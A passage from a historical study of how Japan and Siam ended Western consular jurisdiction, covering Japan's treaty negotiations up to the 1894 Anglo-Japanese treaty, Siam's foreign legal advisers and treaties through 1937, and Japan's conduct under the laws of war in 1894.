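Meanwhile, consular jurisdiction was hindering ordinary government. Harry Parkes, who had negotiated Siam's supplementary agreement in 1856 and was now British minister in Tokyo, insisted that British subjects answered only to British law, so in his view Japan could not enforce even its 1873 quarantine rules against them. The United States and the Netherlands thought foreigners should obey Japanese laws, provided consuls tried offenders, and Britain later moved towards this position. But a consul who applied only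 his own country's law could not convict anyone of an act it did not forbid.

In the 1870s Japan tried to bargain with the powers separately. In 1873 Italy was ready to give up some of its legal protection so that Italian merchants could reach the inland silk districts, but the other powers made it back down. Terashima Munenori, foreign minister in the later 1870s, put tariffs first because the government needed money. The United States accepted his terms, but Britain and Germany refused.

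### Foreign judges for Japan, and for Egypt

Inoue Kaoru, who took over the foreign ministry in 1879, first offered terms that would have left most foreign privileges in place. The Dutch minister leaked them to a newspaper. In January 1882 Inoue tried to get round the most-favoured-nation clauses by meeting the ministers of twelve treaty powers together in Tokyo. According to the reference work American Foreign Relations, Japan proposed ending consular jurisdiction after five years, with foreign judges sitting in Japanese courts during the transition. In return, foreigners would gain wider rights of residence and land tenure, and eventually access to the whole country. By 1885 the powers accepted that the treaties needed revising. A formal conference opened on 1 May 1886 and, after many sessions, approved a draft convention on jurisdiction.

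The draft went further than the offer of 1882. Foreign judges would form the majority in cases involving foreigners, and Japan promised to submit its new codes and the organization of its courts to the powers for approval. To make Japan look ready for these terms, Inoue had a hall built in Tokyo, the Rokumeikan, where ministers and their wives wore Western dress and danced with foreign diplomats.

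Egypt provided a working example, and Fukuchi Gen'ichirō, a member of the Iwakura mission, had gone to study the plans for it in 1873. Egypt's mixed courts opened in 1876 and took over most civil cases involving foreigners from the consulates. They applied codes that a French lawyer had based on French law. Because their authority formally came from the khedive, the hereditary governor, some accounts have treated them as a recovery of Egyptian sovereignty. Todd disagrees, because Western judges nominated by their own governments held the majority, and the courts successfully resisted attempts by the Egyptian government, and later by the British who controlled it, to regulate them. The courts governed much of Egypt's economic life until 1949.

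Egypt gained something from the courts, because a merchant could now sue foreigners of several nationalities in one place instead of going from consulate to consulate. But the courts also made foreign jurisdiction more workable, and so easier to keep. Japan's plan included a time limit, which might have brought foreign jurisdiction to an end. Its critics had no reason to be confident of that, since foreign governments would have approved the codes and foreign judges would have decided the cases.

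Public opinion had turned before the details were known. In October 1886 a British steamer, the *Normanton*, sank off the coast of Japan. The captain and most of his European crew escaped in the lifeboats, but all twenty-five Japanese passengers drowned. A consular inquiry in Kobe cleared the captain. After Japanese protests, a British court in Yokohama sentenced him to three months in prison.

Inoue's plan also had opponents inside the government. Boissonade wrote against it, and the agriculture minister, Tani Kanjō, came home from Europe and resigned over it. The future foreign minister Komura Jutarō, then a translator in the ministry, considered leaking the proposals to a nationalist society. Inoue suspended the conference in July 1887 and resigned in September. Petitioners gathered in Tokyo to demand equal treaties, free speech and lower land taxes. In December the government used a new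 public order law to expel some 570 of its critics from the city.

### The constitution, the bomb and the civil code

Ōkuma Shigenobu, foreign minister from 1888, went back to negotiating with the powers one at a time. In November 1888 Japan signed a treaty with Mexico that let Mexicans travel and live inland if they accepted Japanese courts. Few Mexicans lived in Japan, but the treaty set a precedent that let Japan argue that other powers could have the same access only on the same condition. The American minister signed a treaty in February 1889 that would have ended consular courts after five years, and Germany and Russia followed with nearly identical ones. The American minister's successor opposed the American treaty, and Secretary of State James G. Blaine never sent it to the Senate.

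Ōkuma had reduced the foreign judges to a few seats on the highest court, but his opponents thought even that was too many. The constitution that the emperor issued on 11 February 1889 strengthened their case. It followed largely Prussian lines and provided for an elected lower house and for courts that judged according to law. Critics argued that it reserved public office to Japanese subjects, so appointing foreign judges would violate it. The London *Times* printed Ōkuma's terms in April, and the Tokyo newspaper *Nippon* published them in Japanese from the end of May. Ayako Hotta-Lister reports a belief that Komura passed the text to *Nippon* (in Cortazzi, Hoare and colleagues, *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties*, 1999). On 18 October a member of a nationalist society threw a bomb at Ōkuma's carriage and then killed himself. Ōkuma lost a leg, the cabinet fell, and Japan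 never again offered to appoint foreign judges.

The foreign merchants of Yokohama had wanted more safeguards but were now to get none. They wrote to the *Times*, and in September 1890 they held what the organizers called the biggest foreign meeting since the attacks on foreigners in the 1860s. The large trading firms stayed away, and Western governments paid little attention. That year Britain stated its own conditions. Japanese jurisdiction would have to wait five years, and the new codes would have to operate satisfactorily for the final year.

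A year later, in May 1891, a policeman wounded the heir to the Russian throne with a sword at Ōtsu. Ministers wanted the policeman executed to appease Russia, and pressed the judges to use a law that protected Japan's own imperial family. The court held that this law did not cover a foreign prince and sentenced him to life imprisonment for attempted murder. The foreign minister, Aoki Shūzō, resigned over the attack, and his talks with Britain stopped. But the judges had applied the code against their government's wishes, which foreign critics had said Japanese courts would not do.

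By then the civil code was in trouble. In the 1870s officials had tried and failed to enact a nearly literal translation of the French code. Boissonade and Japanese colleagues then drafted a code that the government enacted in 1890, to take effect in 1893. The law professor Hozumi Yatsuka attacked its family law in 1891 and warned that loyalty and filial piety would perish. Lawyers trained in English law joined the attack, partly out of rivalry with those trained in French law. In 1892 the new parliament postponed the code until the end of 1896. Three Japanese professors rewrote it, drawing heavily on a German draft, and kept the legal authority of the head of a household over its members. Parliament passed the new code in two parts, in 1896 and 1898.

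When Britain signed the revised treaty in 1894, therefore, Japan had no civil code in force at all.

### The treaty of 16 July 1894

Aoki returned to the negotiations as a diplomat for the foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, and the talks moved to London, away from the Tokyo press. Mutsu faced a parliamentary campaign to enforce the old treaties strictly, which would confine foreigners to the ports and a limited area around them. Some politicians wanted to repudiate the treaties outright. The historian Nigel Brailey, writing in Cortazzi and colleagues, suggests that the powers were perhaps less making concessions than trying to keep Japan from rejecting them. Britain had other reasons to be accommodating. Russia was building a railway across Siberia, and British opinion outside the treaty ports had come to see the closed Japanese interior as a missed market.

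The talks ended as Japan and China were moving troops into Korea. By Mutsu's account, the British foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, almost refused to sign because of a report that Japanese diplomats had demanded the dismissal of a British naval instructor in Korea. Aoki and Kimberley signed on 16 July 1894. Japanese and Chinese ships exchanged fire nine days later, and Japan declared war on 1 August. Bälz and Dröll date the treaty to 1895, after most of the fighting, but the treaty text shows that the year was 1894. Victory over China therefore cannot have persuaded Britain to sign, though it may have hurried some of the governments that signed later.

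The text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation* has twenty-two articles, with a protocol and a tariff. These were the main terms:

- **Courts.** British jurisdiction would cease "absolutely and without notice" on the day the treaty took effect, and Japanese courts would take over. British subjects would have the same access to judges and lawyers as Japanese subjects.
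- **The interior.** Subjects of each country could travel, live and trade anywhere in the other. In Japan they could own houses and warehouses, but could only lease land.
- **The settlements.** The foreign quarters of the ports would become part of the surrounding Japanese towns. Existing perpetual leases would continue on their old conditions.
- **Delay.** The treaty could not take effect for at least five years. Japan had to give a year's notice, and could not give it before July 1898. After that the treaty would run for twelve years.
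- **Tariffs.** Fixed rates replaced the old general level of about 5 percent on the main British goods, for example 8 percent on cotton yarn, 10 percent on cotton cloth and 5 percent on rails. Japan could set its own duties on goods outside the list.

In a separate note, Japan undertook not to give the year's notice until the parts of its codes that were still suspended had come into force. This gave the reformers in Tokyo a deadline, which they barely met. The last books of the civil code took effect on 16 July 1898. A suspended part of the old commercial code also came into force that month because its replacement was not ready, and it lasted less than a year.

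Japan could not change the tariff rates annexed to the treaty without British consent, which makes it hard to accept Jaluzot's reading that the treaty restored Japan's control over its tariff. Hotta-Lister treats the lack of tariff autonomy as the treaty's main shortcoming, and Japan did not obtain that autonomy until 1911. The treaty did change the most-favoured-nation clause, which now bound both sides, though only in commerce and navigation.

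Other governments followed the British, but several set conditions first. The United States held out for the right to restrict Japanese labourers and signed in November 1894. France signed in August 1896, after obtaining a promise that its courts would stay until Japan was actually applying the new codes. In March 1896 Ernest Satow, the British minister in Tokyo, noted a report that the Germans would not sign until Japan ordered an ironclad and a cruiser from them. Germany signed that April. In October 1895 Satow had agreed with a missionary friend that the powers should have accepted Japan's offer of 1882. By refusing it, they had lost the foreign judges that Inoue had been willing to give them.

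Most of the new treaties took effect on 17 July 1899, and those with France and Austria-Hungary on 4 August. The foreign newspapers kept publishing, and there was no rush of arrests. Some disputes continued. When Japan taxed the buildings on land that foreigners held under perpetual leases, Britain, France and Germany took the question to arbitration at The Hague, and Japan lost in 1905.

### The charge of double standards

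In outline the two programmes look alike, and for a long time the Ottomans were ahead.

| | Ottoman Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Penal code on French lines | 1858 | 1882 |
| Commercial code | 1850 | 1890, partly in force from 1893, replaced in 1899 |
| Civil code | 1869–76, from Islamic law | 1896–98, with strong German influence |
| Constitution | 1876, parliament closed in 1878 | 1889, parliament from 1890 |

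People at the time complained that Western governments asked non-Western states for proofs that they did not ask of one another. The American missionary D. C. Greene attacked foreign jurisdiction in Japan in an 1884 pamphlet, and Alessandro Paternostro, an Italian legal adviser to the Japanese government, made a detailed case against it in an 1890 lecture in Tokyo. Some of the best evidence for the charge comes from their opponents. James Hoare, in Cortazzi and colleagues, concludes that for British merchants in the ports Japan's modernization "was never enough". In 1881 a writer in Yokohama's *Japan Gazette* complained that the new Japanese system had no juries, an institution he traced to Alfred the Great. In 1892 the lawyer F. V. Dickins told a congress in London that Japan would not be fully modern until it gave up the Japanese language, though he did not make treaty revision depend on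 it. Yet an Englishman in Berlin or Paris lived under codes much like the new Japanese ones and had no consul to try his cases.

The defence of consular courts is stronger for the 1850s than for the 1890s. Hugh Cortazzi, a former British ambassador to Japan, points out that when the treaties began, Japan used torture and had no properly published civil or criminal code, and that mistreatment of British merchants could have led to something worse than consular courts. Bälz and Dröll also think the concern about Japanese law was not necessarily a pretext, although the powers were in no hurry to give up favourable terms. They add that Europe's reforms were often recent, and that Prussia, for example, adopted the rule against punishment without law only in 1851. Once Japan had abolished torture and published its penal code, the argument depended on whether judges applied the law fairly, which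 was much harder to prove either way.

The Berlin treaty kept consular jurisdiction in newly independent Serbia and Romania for the time being, but within a few years the powers had largely given it up or stopped using it. Both countries had legal codes based on European models. The Ottoman Empire largely did too, and Ottoman reformers concluded that a Muslim ruler had to meet a different test. Japan's success complicates this explanation, because Japan was not Christian either. Kayaoglu attributes the different outcomes for Japan and the Ottoman Empire to how firmly each state had established its own law over competing ones, and the Ottomans did keep religious and state courts side by side.

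Japan also had more left to offer than the Ottoman Empire. It kept foreigners out of its interior until 1899, and Inoue, Ōkuma and Mutsu each offered to open it in exchange for jurisdiction over foreigners. The Ottoman government had allowed foreigners to trade throughout the empire since 1838 and to own land since 1867. By the time its courts resembled European ones, foreign merchants had little more to gain by giving up consular jurisdiction.

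## What did foreign legal advisers win for Siam and Japan?

Siam and Japan hired Western lawyers to help them regain jurisdiction over foreigners. Japan's advisers drafted codes and diplomatic notes, and mostly left the bargaining to Japanese ministers and envoys. Siam's advisers also negotiated directly with European governments. Between 1904 and 1925 they worked on each of the main treaties that moved French and British subjects out of the consular courts. Siam gave up land in the treaties of 1904, 1907 and 1909. In 1925 it gave up no land, but promised to keep employing Europeans.

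### Who the advisers worked for

An adviser was an employee of the government that hired him. Edward Strobel, a professor of international law at Harvard, signed a two-year contract with Siam in Paris for £3,000 a year, a house in Bangkok and his travel costs. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, had too few trained officials. He wrote in 1899 that employing foreigners was like having "ready-made textbooks" (quoted in Numnonda, *The First American Advisers in Thai History*). The first General Adviser, the Belgian jurist Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, described his role as purely consultative. He had no executive power, but he could give his opinion on any reform or abuse without being asked.

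An adviser's own country sometimes expected to benefit from his appointment. In 1916 William Hornibrook, the American minister in Bangkok, complained that Strobel's successor, Jens Westengard, had neglected American interests and that Siam had appointed 177 British subjects during his term. Oblas, in *Treaty Revision and the Role of the American Foreign Affairs Adviser 1909-1925*, a study of the Thai foreign ministry's files, cites this as evidence of Westengard's loyalty to Siam. Georges Padoux was in a more awkward position. He directed the drafting of Siam's penal code from 1905 and, according to *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, a 1956 thesis by the Thai diplomat Suthiwartnarueput, was also French consul-general in Bangkok. His French ties may have helped Siam, since France could more easily trust courts that applied a Frenchman's code.

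The treaty powers judged Siamese courts by Western law, and the Harvard professor Siam sent to argue for its sovereignty could answer them in the same terms. Oblas compares the adviser and Siam to a lawyer and client. The adviser drafted proposals, criticized the other side's clauses and argued the case, while Siam decided what to ask for.

### Boissonade and Denison in Japan

Gustave Boissonade came to Tokyo from the Paris law faculty in 1873 to work for the justice ministry. He drafted the penal code and the first civil code, and trained Japanese judges. In 1875 he found officials torturing a prisoner in a Tokyo court building and pressed the ministry to abolish torture, which it did four years later.

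Boissonade's main contribution to treaty revision was to oppose Inoue Kaoru's plan for courts with a majority of foreign judges. In a memorandum of June 1887, he argued that the plan would leave Japan worse off than the consular courts did. Japanese defendants came before Japanese judges under the existing treaties, but under the plan they would face a foreign majority whenever the other party was a foreigner. Boissonade also objected to submitting Japan's codes to the powers, because that would let foreign governments interfere in Japanese legislation. Opponents of the plan secretly printed and circulated the memorandum. Boissonade did not defeat the plan alone, since Inoue had already lost support in the cabinet and among the public. But because Boissonade was a French jurist, Inoue could hardly dismiss his objections as hostility to foreigners.

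Henry Willard Denison, an American, knew consular jurisdiction at first hand, having worked at the American consulate in Yokohama and practised law in the port before he joined the Japanese foreign ministry in 1880. He stayed until his death in 1914, and drafted or polished the English texts of much of Japan's diplomacy, including its work on treaty revision and its notes to Russia before the war of 1904. Aoki Shūzō, however, conducted the London talks that led to the treaty of 1894. Denison's contribution is hard to measure, partly by his own choice. Shidehara Kijūrō, a junior official who later became foreign minister, recalled asking Denison for his drafts of the notes to Russia, which Denison burned so that the credit would stay with his minister, Komura Jutarō.

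### Why Siam turned to Americans

In 1891 Chulalongkorn reasoned that a British adviser would worry France and a French one would worry Britain, so he wanted someone from a neutral country. In 1892 he appointed Rolin-Jaequemyns, who, like James Lorimer, was a founder of the Institute of International Law. In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in support of a French claim to the land east of the Mekong. Britain declined to intervene. Siam gave up the territory, paid an indemnity and let French troops occupy the port of Chantabun until Siam had carried out the terms. When the two governments disagreed about what the terms meant, Siam asked for arbitration and France refused.

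By 1902 Rolin-Jaequemyns was leaving because of poor health, and the Siamese had concluded that a Belgian could offer advice but not protection, because Belgium depended too much on Britain and France to take Siam's side. Phya Suriya, the Siamese minister in Paris, looked for a successor in Europe. He rejected a Dutch candidate because he thought the Dutch too friendly with the French, then proposed an American, noting that the United States opposed the break-up of China and had become an Asian power through its war with Spain. Prince Devawongse, the foreign minister, later said that there was "no danger from America of annexation". Strobel, an American, began work in Bangkok at the end of 1903, and Americans held the post for the next two decades.

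### The Chiang Mai court and the registers

Siam already had a model for the courts in its later treaties. British subjects from Burma traded and cut teak around Chiang Mai in the north, weeks' travel from the consul in Bangkok, and the British authorities in India wanted disputes there settled locally. Under a treaty of 1883, cases involving British subjects in three northern provinces went first to a Siamese judge, whose court came to be called the International Court.

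The British consul could attend the trial, read the record and comment. If the defendant was British, the consul could also move the case to his own court by written request before judgment, a power lawyers called evocation. Evocation left the final say with the consul, but he used it only three times between 1884 and 1902.

Siam next tried to limit who could claim foreign protection. It regarded many of the people on the French lists as its own subjects, including the descendants of prisoners taken in wars decades earlier. Devawongse remarked that on this principle France might claim him too, since he had Cambodian ancestors. According to Suthiwartnarueput, France registered about 6,000 people between 1893 and 1897 and 8,000 more in the next fourteen months, when Siam seemed likely to accept whatever lists existed. His total of 14,000 by 1899 is less than half of Wan Waithayakon's figure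 for 1896, though it may leave out children.

In London in 1897, Chulalongkorn told the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, that he wanted an agreement with Britain first, to use as a precedent with France. Devawongse signed the agreement in November 1899. It allowed British subjects of European descent to pass the right to registration to children and grandchildren born in Siam, but those of Asian descent could pass it only to their children. The two governments would investigate doubtful cases together. France rejected joint inquiries as an insult to its dignity, but in 1904 it accepted the one-generation limit for Asians.

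### Land for jurisdiction, 1899–1909

The agreement of 1899 cost Siam no territory, unlike the three treaties that followed it.

| Agreement | Land | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1899 | None | Siamese courts took over the grandchildren of Asian British subjects, and others who no longer qualified for registration |
| France, 1904 | Siam ceded Melouprey, Bassac, the part of Luang Prabang west of the Mekong, and the port of Krat | The International Court heard cases involving French subjects in four northern provinces |
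| France, 1907 | Siam ceded Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon, and got back Krat and the district of Dan Sai | French Asian subjects came under Siamese courts throughout the country |
| Britain, 1909 | Siam ceded its rights over the Malay states of Kelantan, Trengganu, Kedah and Perlis | All British subjects came under Siamese courts, with European advisers on the bench |

The treaty of 1904 replaced one that Phya Suriya had signed in 1902, before Strobel's appointment. Under the earlier treaty, Siam would have ceded Melouprey and Bassac, about 12,000 square miles, but French colonial politicians thought it too generous to Siam and France never ratified it. Siam then had to give up Luang Prabang and Krat as well, and lost the right to question doubtful registrations. In return it got the clause on the northern court, and French troops left Chantabun. Strobel told the king that refusing would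 only bring harsher demands later, and that he would resign if the government rejected his advice.

Historians disagree about who thought of the 1907 exchange. Numnonda credits Strobel, who answered a French request for the Cambodian provinces by asking for jurisdiction over French Asian subjects, a move Numnonda calls a "master stroke". Suthiwartnarueput traces the idea to Fernand Bernard, the French officer surveying the new frontier, who recommended the same bargain to his government in June 1906, including the return of Krat and Dan Sai. If this dating is right, France was already receptive when Strobel made his proposal, which would explain why the talks took only about a month. Neither man invented the demand for jurisdiction, which Siam had been making since at least 1904.

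The treaty contained several guarantees, although Numnonda also writes that France gave up its rights without any. People who had registered before March 1907 went to international courts, where the consul kept his power of evocation, which let him remove cases. Two European judges had to sign every judgment on appeal from those courts. Only people who registered later came under the ordinary courts like any Siamese. The consul's power covered fewer kinds of case as Siam enacted its codes, and he could no longer remove cases under the penal code once it came into force in September 1908. French citizens stayed under their consuls.

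The British treaty of March 1909 gave Siamese courts jurisdiction over Europeans too. In 1910, a Siamese rice trader could sue a British merchant for debt in a Siamese court. But a European legal adviser sat with the Siamese judges, and his opinion prevailed if the defendant was of European descent. In cases against Asian British subjects, who made up most of the roughly 10,000 British subjects in Siam, the adviser attended but the Siamese judges decided.

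Japan had refused to accept any foreign judges after the attack on Ōkuma in 1889. Siam had no parliament to object, and Strobel kept the details of the British talks almost entirely between himself and the king. Many court officials hated giving up territory and resented being told so little. When Strobel died in January 1908, the British minister, Ralph Paget, threatened to go home unless Siam let Westengard take over the negotiation.

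Strobel thought the Malay states were a source of trouble and said he would rather give them away for nothing, if not for appearances. Chulalongkorn had written in 1891 that Siam would miss only the *bunga mas*, the gold and silver flowers the states sent as tribute. Neither government consulted the Malay rulers. Some Siamese newspapers suspected that Siam had given up far too much, since improvements in its courts would soon have brought the same concessions.

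Later events partly support the newspapers. Denmark accepted similar terms in 1913 in return for property and travel rights, and after 1909 no power took land in exchange for giving up jurisdiction. But in 1909 and 1910 the State Department turned down a treaty on the British model, partly because the United States would get nothing comparable to the territory Britain had gained, and it preferred to wait for Siam's legal codes. Ceding land therefore probably won Siam concessions on jurisdiction some years earlier, and it settled frontier disputes that could have led to another crisis like that of 1893. Many people in Siam also assumed that France would sooner or later take Battambang and Siem Reap without giving anything in return.

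The new courts gave the consuls little to complain about. Siam reported in 1919 that the British consul had removed no cases since 1909, and that the Court of Appeal had upheld his objections in six of the 1,947 cases involving British subjects in the international courts. Siam was arguing its own case, and European advisers sat in many of the trials, so these figures are weaker evidence about Siamese judges working alone.

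### Sayre in Paris and London

In 1920 the United States agreed to give up its consular court and to accept Siam's tariff autonomy once the other powers did so, keeping only a temporary right of evocation. Siam hoped the European powers would follow, but Britain called further talks premature, and the negotiations with France dragged on.

Francis Sayre, a Harvard law professor and a son-in-law of President Woodrow Wilson, became Adviser in Foreign Affairs in 1923. In May 1924 he told King Vajiravudh that he was leaving because of his children's health. The king mentioned that talks with the European envoys in Bangkok had often failed. Sayre suggested going to the European governments directly, and the king asked whether he would do it himself. Sayre set off with authority to negotiate treaties in one capital after another.

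In Paris in December, Sayre found that the two sides interpreted the draft French treaty differently. With help from Fernand Pila, the French minister to Siam, he settled the text and a date for signing. Then news came that a Siamese man had assaulted a Frenchwoman in Rajburi. The French foreign ministry postponed the signing until it knew whether the motive was hatred of foreigners. The attacker turned out to have been drunk. But Siam had not followed Sayre's advice to send a foreign adviser to the investigation, and the French now wanted to wait for the trial. Sayre persuaded them to sign at once, on 14 February 1925, with a note reserving France's right to ask for more safeguards if the trial revealed a problem.

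Jurisdiction over French citizens now moved from their consuls to Siam's international courts, and would pass to the ordinary courts when the codes were complete. For five years after that, the consul could still remove cases against them. France had also asked for French lawyers on the code commission, in the courts and at the law school, and for French lessons in Siamese schools. It described these requests as wishes that Siam could freely grant, and Siam agreed to them.

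Britain was harder to persuade because its subjects had held full property and travel rights in Siam since 1909, so Siam had little left to offer. Friends arranged for Sayre to meet the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, in February 1925. Chamberlain would let import duties rise from 3 to 5 percent, but he did not want to consider changing the courts until five years after the codes were finished.

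Sayre replied that Britain would be safer under the American terms. Under the treaty of 1909, the consul's right of evocation shrank with each new code and would disappear with the last. The American version covered every subject, extended to the Court of Appeal and lasted five years beyond the codes. Siam also had no plans to dismiss its European legal advisers, many of whom were British, so Britain would in practice have both the advisers and the right of evocation. On tariffs, he argued that Siamese farmers needed cheap imports and that high duties would hurt them more than British merchants. If Britain still worried, Siam could agree to a temporary ceiling on duties on the main British goods.

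Chamberlain wrote to a colleague the next day that there was a good deal to be said for the proposal. On 6 March Sayre put the case to officials from four departments, and by the end of the month he had drafts that he thought were better than anyone in Bangkok had expected. In June, while Sayre was in The Hague to sign the Dutch treaty, the British minister in Bangkok sent London a list of objections. Sayre hurried back and persuaded the British to drop most of them. Siam answered the rest with assurances in an exchange of notes that it would keep a reasonable number of European legal advisers for a time, a fair share of them British, and would hire an English lawyer to teach at the law school.

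Britain and Siam signed their treaty on 14 July 1925. British subjects of any descent came under the ordinary Siamese courts, without special benches. For ten years, Siam could not charge more than 5 percent duty on certain British goods. The remaining powers signed by July 1926, and Siam's new tariff took effect in March 1927.

### The advisers' share and the ministers'

Suthiwartnarueput gives Sayre most of the credit for the 1925 treaties, but he may have favoured Sayre, who had opened his private papers to him. Oblas thinks the French treaty was nearly complete when Sayre arrived, because Prince Charoon, the Siamese minister in Paris, had done the preparatory work between 1919 and 1923. The evidence for Sayre's influence is stronger in the London negotiations. He reported British officials as saying that signing the treaty reversed the policy they had settled on, and Chamberlain's own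 letter shows that he changed his mind.

Numnonda's high opinion of Strobel rests heavily on dispatches from the American and British ministers in Bangkok. The American minister was proud of a compatriot, and the British minister, Paget, was negotiating for land that Strobel was willing to give up. But Chulalongkorn had neither motive, and he once wrote that Siam could hardly run its administration without Strobel.

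Devawongse's part is easier to miss because he held office throughout. In 1898, five years before Strobel arrived, he resisted Japan's request for consular courts until the Japanese negotiator offered to give them up when Siam completed its legal codes. Siam's treaties with France in 1907 and 1925 and with Britain in 1909 and 1925 also tied the end of foreign privileges to the codes. Devawongse also rejected a French draft of December 1899 that would have let consuls remove cases in which French subjects were the plaintiffs. In 1919 he took the French negotiations away from the American adviser, Eldon James, and gave them to Charoon.

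Westengard urged Devawongse to pursue tariff autonomy, because bargaining for small increases meant paying "heavy prices for slight advantage", but could not convince him that it mattered as much as the courts. James kept pressing for tariff autonomy until senior Siamese diplomats adopted the goal in 1919. This was probably the advisers' clearest influence on what Siam asked for, rather than how it asked.

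Several of those diplomats had started out as the advisers' student assistants, including Charoon and Prince Traidos, who became foreign minister in 1923. King Vajiravudh had already downgraded the advisers' post in 1915. He decided that Westengard's successor, Wolcott Pitkin, was too young to be called General Adviser, and changed the title to Adviser in Foreign Affairs despite American protests.

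### The codes and the last treaties

Siam still had to finish the codes. A committee under Prince Rajburi, the minister of justice, had started on a penal code in 1897, and Padoux's team completed it in 1908. A commission led by French jurists then worked on the rest. It compared the laws of several countries with existing Siamese texts and avoided copying any one foreign code. The civil and commercial code came out in instalments, with the books on general principles and obligations appearing in 1926, contracts in 1929, property in 1932, and family and inheritance in 1935. On 1 October 1935 the last books came into force with new codes of procedure, and the international courts closed.

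Consuls could still have used their right of evocation, which let them remove cases from Siamese courts, until 1940. But the treaties of the 1920s ran for only ten years, after which either side could end them with a year's notice. In November 1936 the foreign minister, Pridi Banomyong, who had a law doctorate from Paris, gave notice to all the treaty powers. Earlier treaties had let each government wait for the others, but now any government that delayed risked having no treaty. Britain signed a new treaty in November 1937 and France in December, and neither treaty included evocation or limits on Siam's tariff.

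## Why did Japan take such care to be seen obeying the laws of war?

Japan declared war on China on 1 August 1894, sixteen days after signing its revised treaty with Britain. That treaty was not yet in force, and the other great powers had not signed theirs. *Sovereignty and “Civilization”* (Lai 2014) argues that defeat or bad conduct in the war could have led Western governments to nullify the new treaties. Nothing in the British treaty provided for that, so the greater risk was that the remaining governments would refuse to sign. European lawyers held that civilized states fought by rules, and the war also gave Japan an opportunity to show foreign officers and reporters that its forces followed them.

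### What the laws of war required

A state's compliance with the laws of war was easier to check than its compliance with the rest of the standard of civilization, because many of the rules of war were written down. The Geneva Convention of 1864 obliged armies to care for the wounded of both sides and to spare hospitals and ambulances. The declaration that the Ottoman government helped write in 1856 abolished privateering, and another of 1868 banned small explosive bullets.

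A conference in Brussels in 1874 drafted fuller rules for war on land. Under the draft, soldiers who wore a recognizable emblem and carried their arms openly were entitled to treatment as prisoners of war. Armies could not kill an enemy who had surrendered, declare that they would take no prisoners, or pillage. No government ratified the text, but in 1880 the Institute of International Law adopted a manual that covered many of the same subjects.

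Japan had joined the Geneva Convention in 1886 and China had not, so the convention did not strictly oblige Japan to nurse Chinese wounded. Lawyers of the time also doubted that the law protected everyone. James Lorimer wrote in 1883 that an international lawyer did not have to apply it "to savages, or even to barbarians". A state that kept the rules against an enemy that ignored them could therefore claim a place among the civilized. Bluntschli had made a similar promise in a reply to the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, which Holland translated for the *Times* in 1881. He wrote that even the most powerful state would gain in honour by sincerely obeying the law of nations.

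### Lawyers, manuals and nurses

The emperor's declaration of war promised that Japan would observe international law. Officers received manuals in Japanese. One, by the lawyer Ariga Nagao, summarized the main treaties and explained how each rule applied in the field. Hara Takashi, a future prime minister, translated the Institute's manual of 1880. The government also attached Ariga to the Second Army and another lawyer, Takahashi Sakuyé, to the fleet. *Master Practitioner of International Law* (Miyazaki 2022), a thesis on Japan's rise, treats these measures as a response to the sinking of the *Kowshing* in the first days of fighting.

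Count Ōyama, who commanded the Second Army, issued a proclamation to his troops, and Holland later judged that they had followed it, with one exception. The Japanese Red Cross had thousands of subscribers and trained women of high rank as nurses. Its hospitals in Hiroshima, Osaka and Tokyo treated the Chinese wounded who were fit to travel.

Ariga and Takahashi then described all this to Europeans. Ariga went to Europe soon after the war and published a book in French in 1896, with a preface by Paul Fauchille, who ran a leading French journal of international law. Ariga recorded payments for requisitioned property, measures against cholera and smallpox, and medical care for captives. He also recorded Chinese soldiers killing and dismembering Japanese prisoners. Takahashi's English book of 1899 dealt mainly with the war at sea, and had a preface by Holland and an introduction by John Westlake,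 professor of international law at Cambridge. A year later Takahashi published a German collection of Western scholars' remarks on it.

Lai points out that both men listed events and orders and seldom discussed theory, which made them seem like neutral recorders. But they chose what to include. Takahashi accused China of killing Japanese non-combatants who, according to Lai, were really spies. China had almost nobody who could answer in a European language. The reformer Zheng Guanying compiled a Chinese pamphlet that included twelve pictures about Japanese killings at Port Arthur, but Lai could not trace a copy.

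### The sinking of the *Kowshing*

On 25 July 1894, a week before the declaration of war, the Japanese cruiser *Naniwa* stopped the steamer *Kowshing* off Korea. According to The Spectator, the *Kowshing* had an English owner, flag and captain, and was carrying eleven hundred Chinese troops. The captain, Galsworthy, agreed to follow the *Naniwa*, but the Chinese on board refused to let him. After about four hours of negotiation, the Japanese captain, Tōgō Heihachirō, opened fire and sank the ship. About 900 Chinese soldiers died.

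Tōgō's boats picked up Galsworthy and his chief officer, Lewis Tamplin. Tamplin's evidence appeared in the *Times* in October. The *Spectator* thought it proved that Tōgō had sent an armed cutter to destroy two lifeboats carrying Chinese soldiers, and that Tamplin had protested. Chinese soldiers on the sinking ship had also been shooting at people in the water.

British newspapers wrote of piracy and an insult to the flag. The Law Officers, the British government's legal advisers, held on 2 August that Britain was entitled to compensation from Japan. Lord Kimberley, the foreign secretary, demanded a full inquiry. The Japanese prime minister, Itō Hirobumi, was reportedly furious with his navy, and his government promised to pay if it found that Japan had broken international law.

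Westlake defended the sinking in a letter that the *Times* printed on 3 August, and Holland followed with one dated 6 August. Holland's argument ran as follows:

1. A war can lawfully begin with a hostile act, without a declaration. Tōgō's boarding of the ship and his threat to use force were acts of war.
2. The *Kowshing* therefore knew that a war existed, at the latest when she received his orders.
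3. She was now a neutral ship serving as a transport for one side. Japan could stop her and take her before a prize court, which decides whether a captured ship is lawful booty. Since Tōgō could not put a crew aboard, he could use whatever force was needed to make her obey.
4. She was also part of a military expedition, which Japan could prevent from reaching its destination.

Holland concluded that Japan owed Britain no apology and the ship's owners no compensation. He accepted that sinking the ship in peacetime would have been a "gross outrage", so his conclusion depended on the claim that a state of war already existed. His reasoning is weak because the same threat both started the war and gave notice of it, so a captain could make his own attack lawful by threatening it first. Holland set aside the reports of firing on men in the water. If true, he wrote, this broke the usages of civilized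 warfare, but only China could complain of it.

Meanwhile the Japanese official Suematsu Kenchō was collecting evidence. When survivors confirmed that the Chinese troops had stopped Galsworthy from obeying, he called this "convenient". His report of 10 August used testimony from Tōgō, Galsworthy and a German passenger, but none from Chinese witnesses. On 7 August Alexander von Siebold, a German in Japan's service, argued the case at the Foreign Office in London. He said Japan had already warned China that it would treat any further dispatch of troops to Korea as hostile, and that France had given Prussia vaguer notice of war in 1870.

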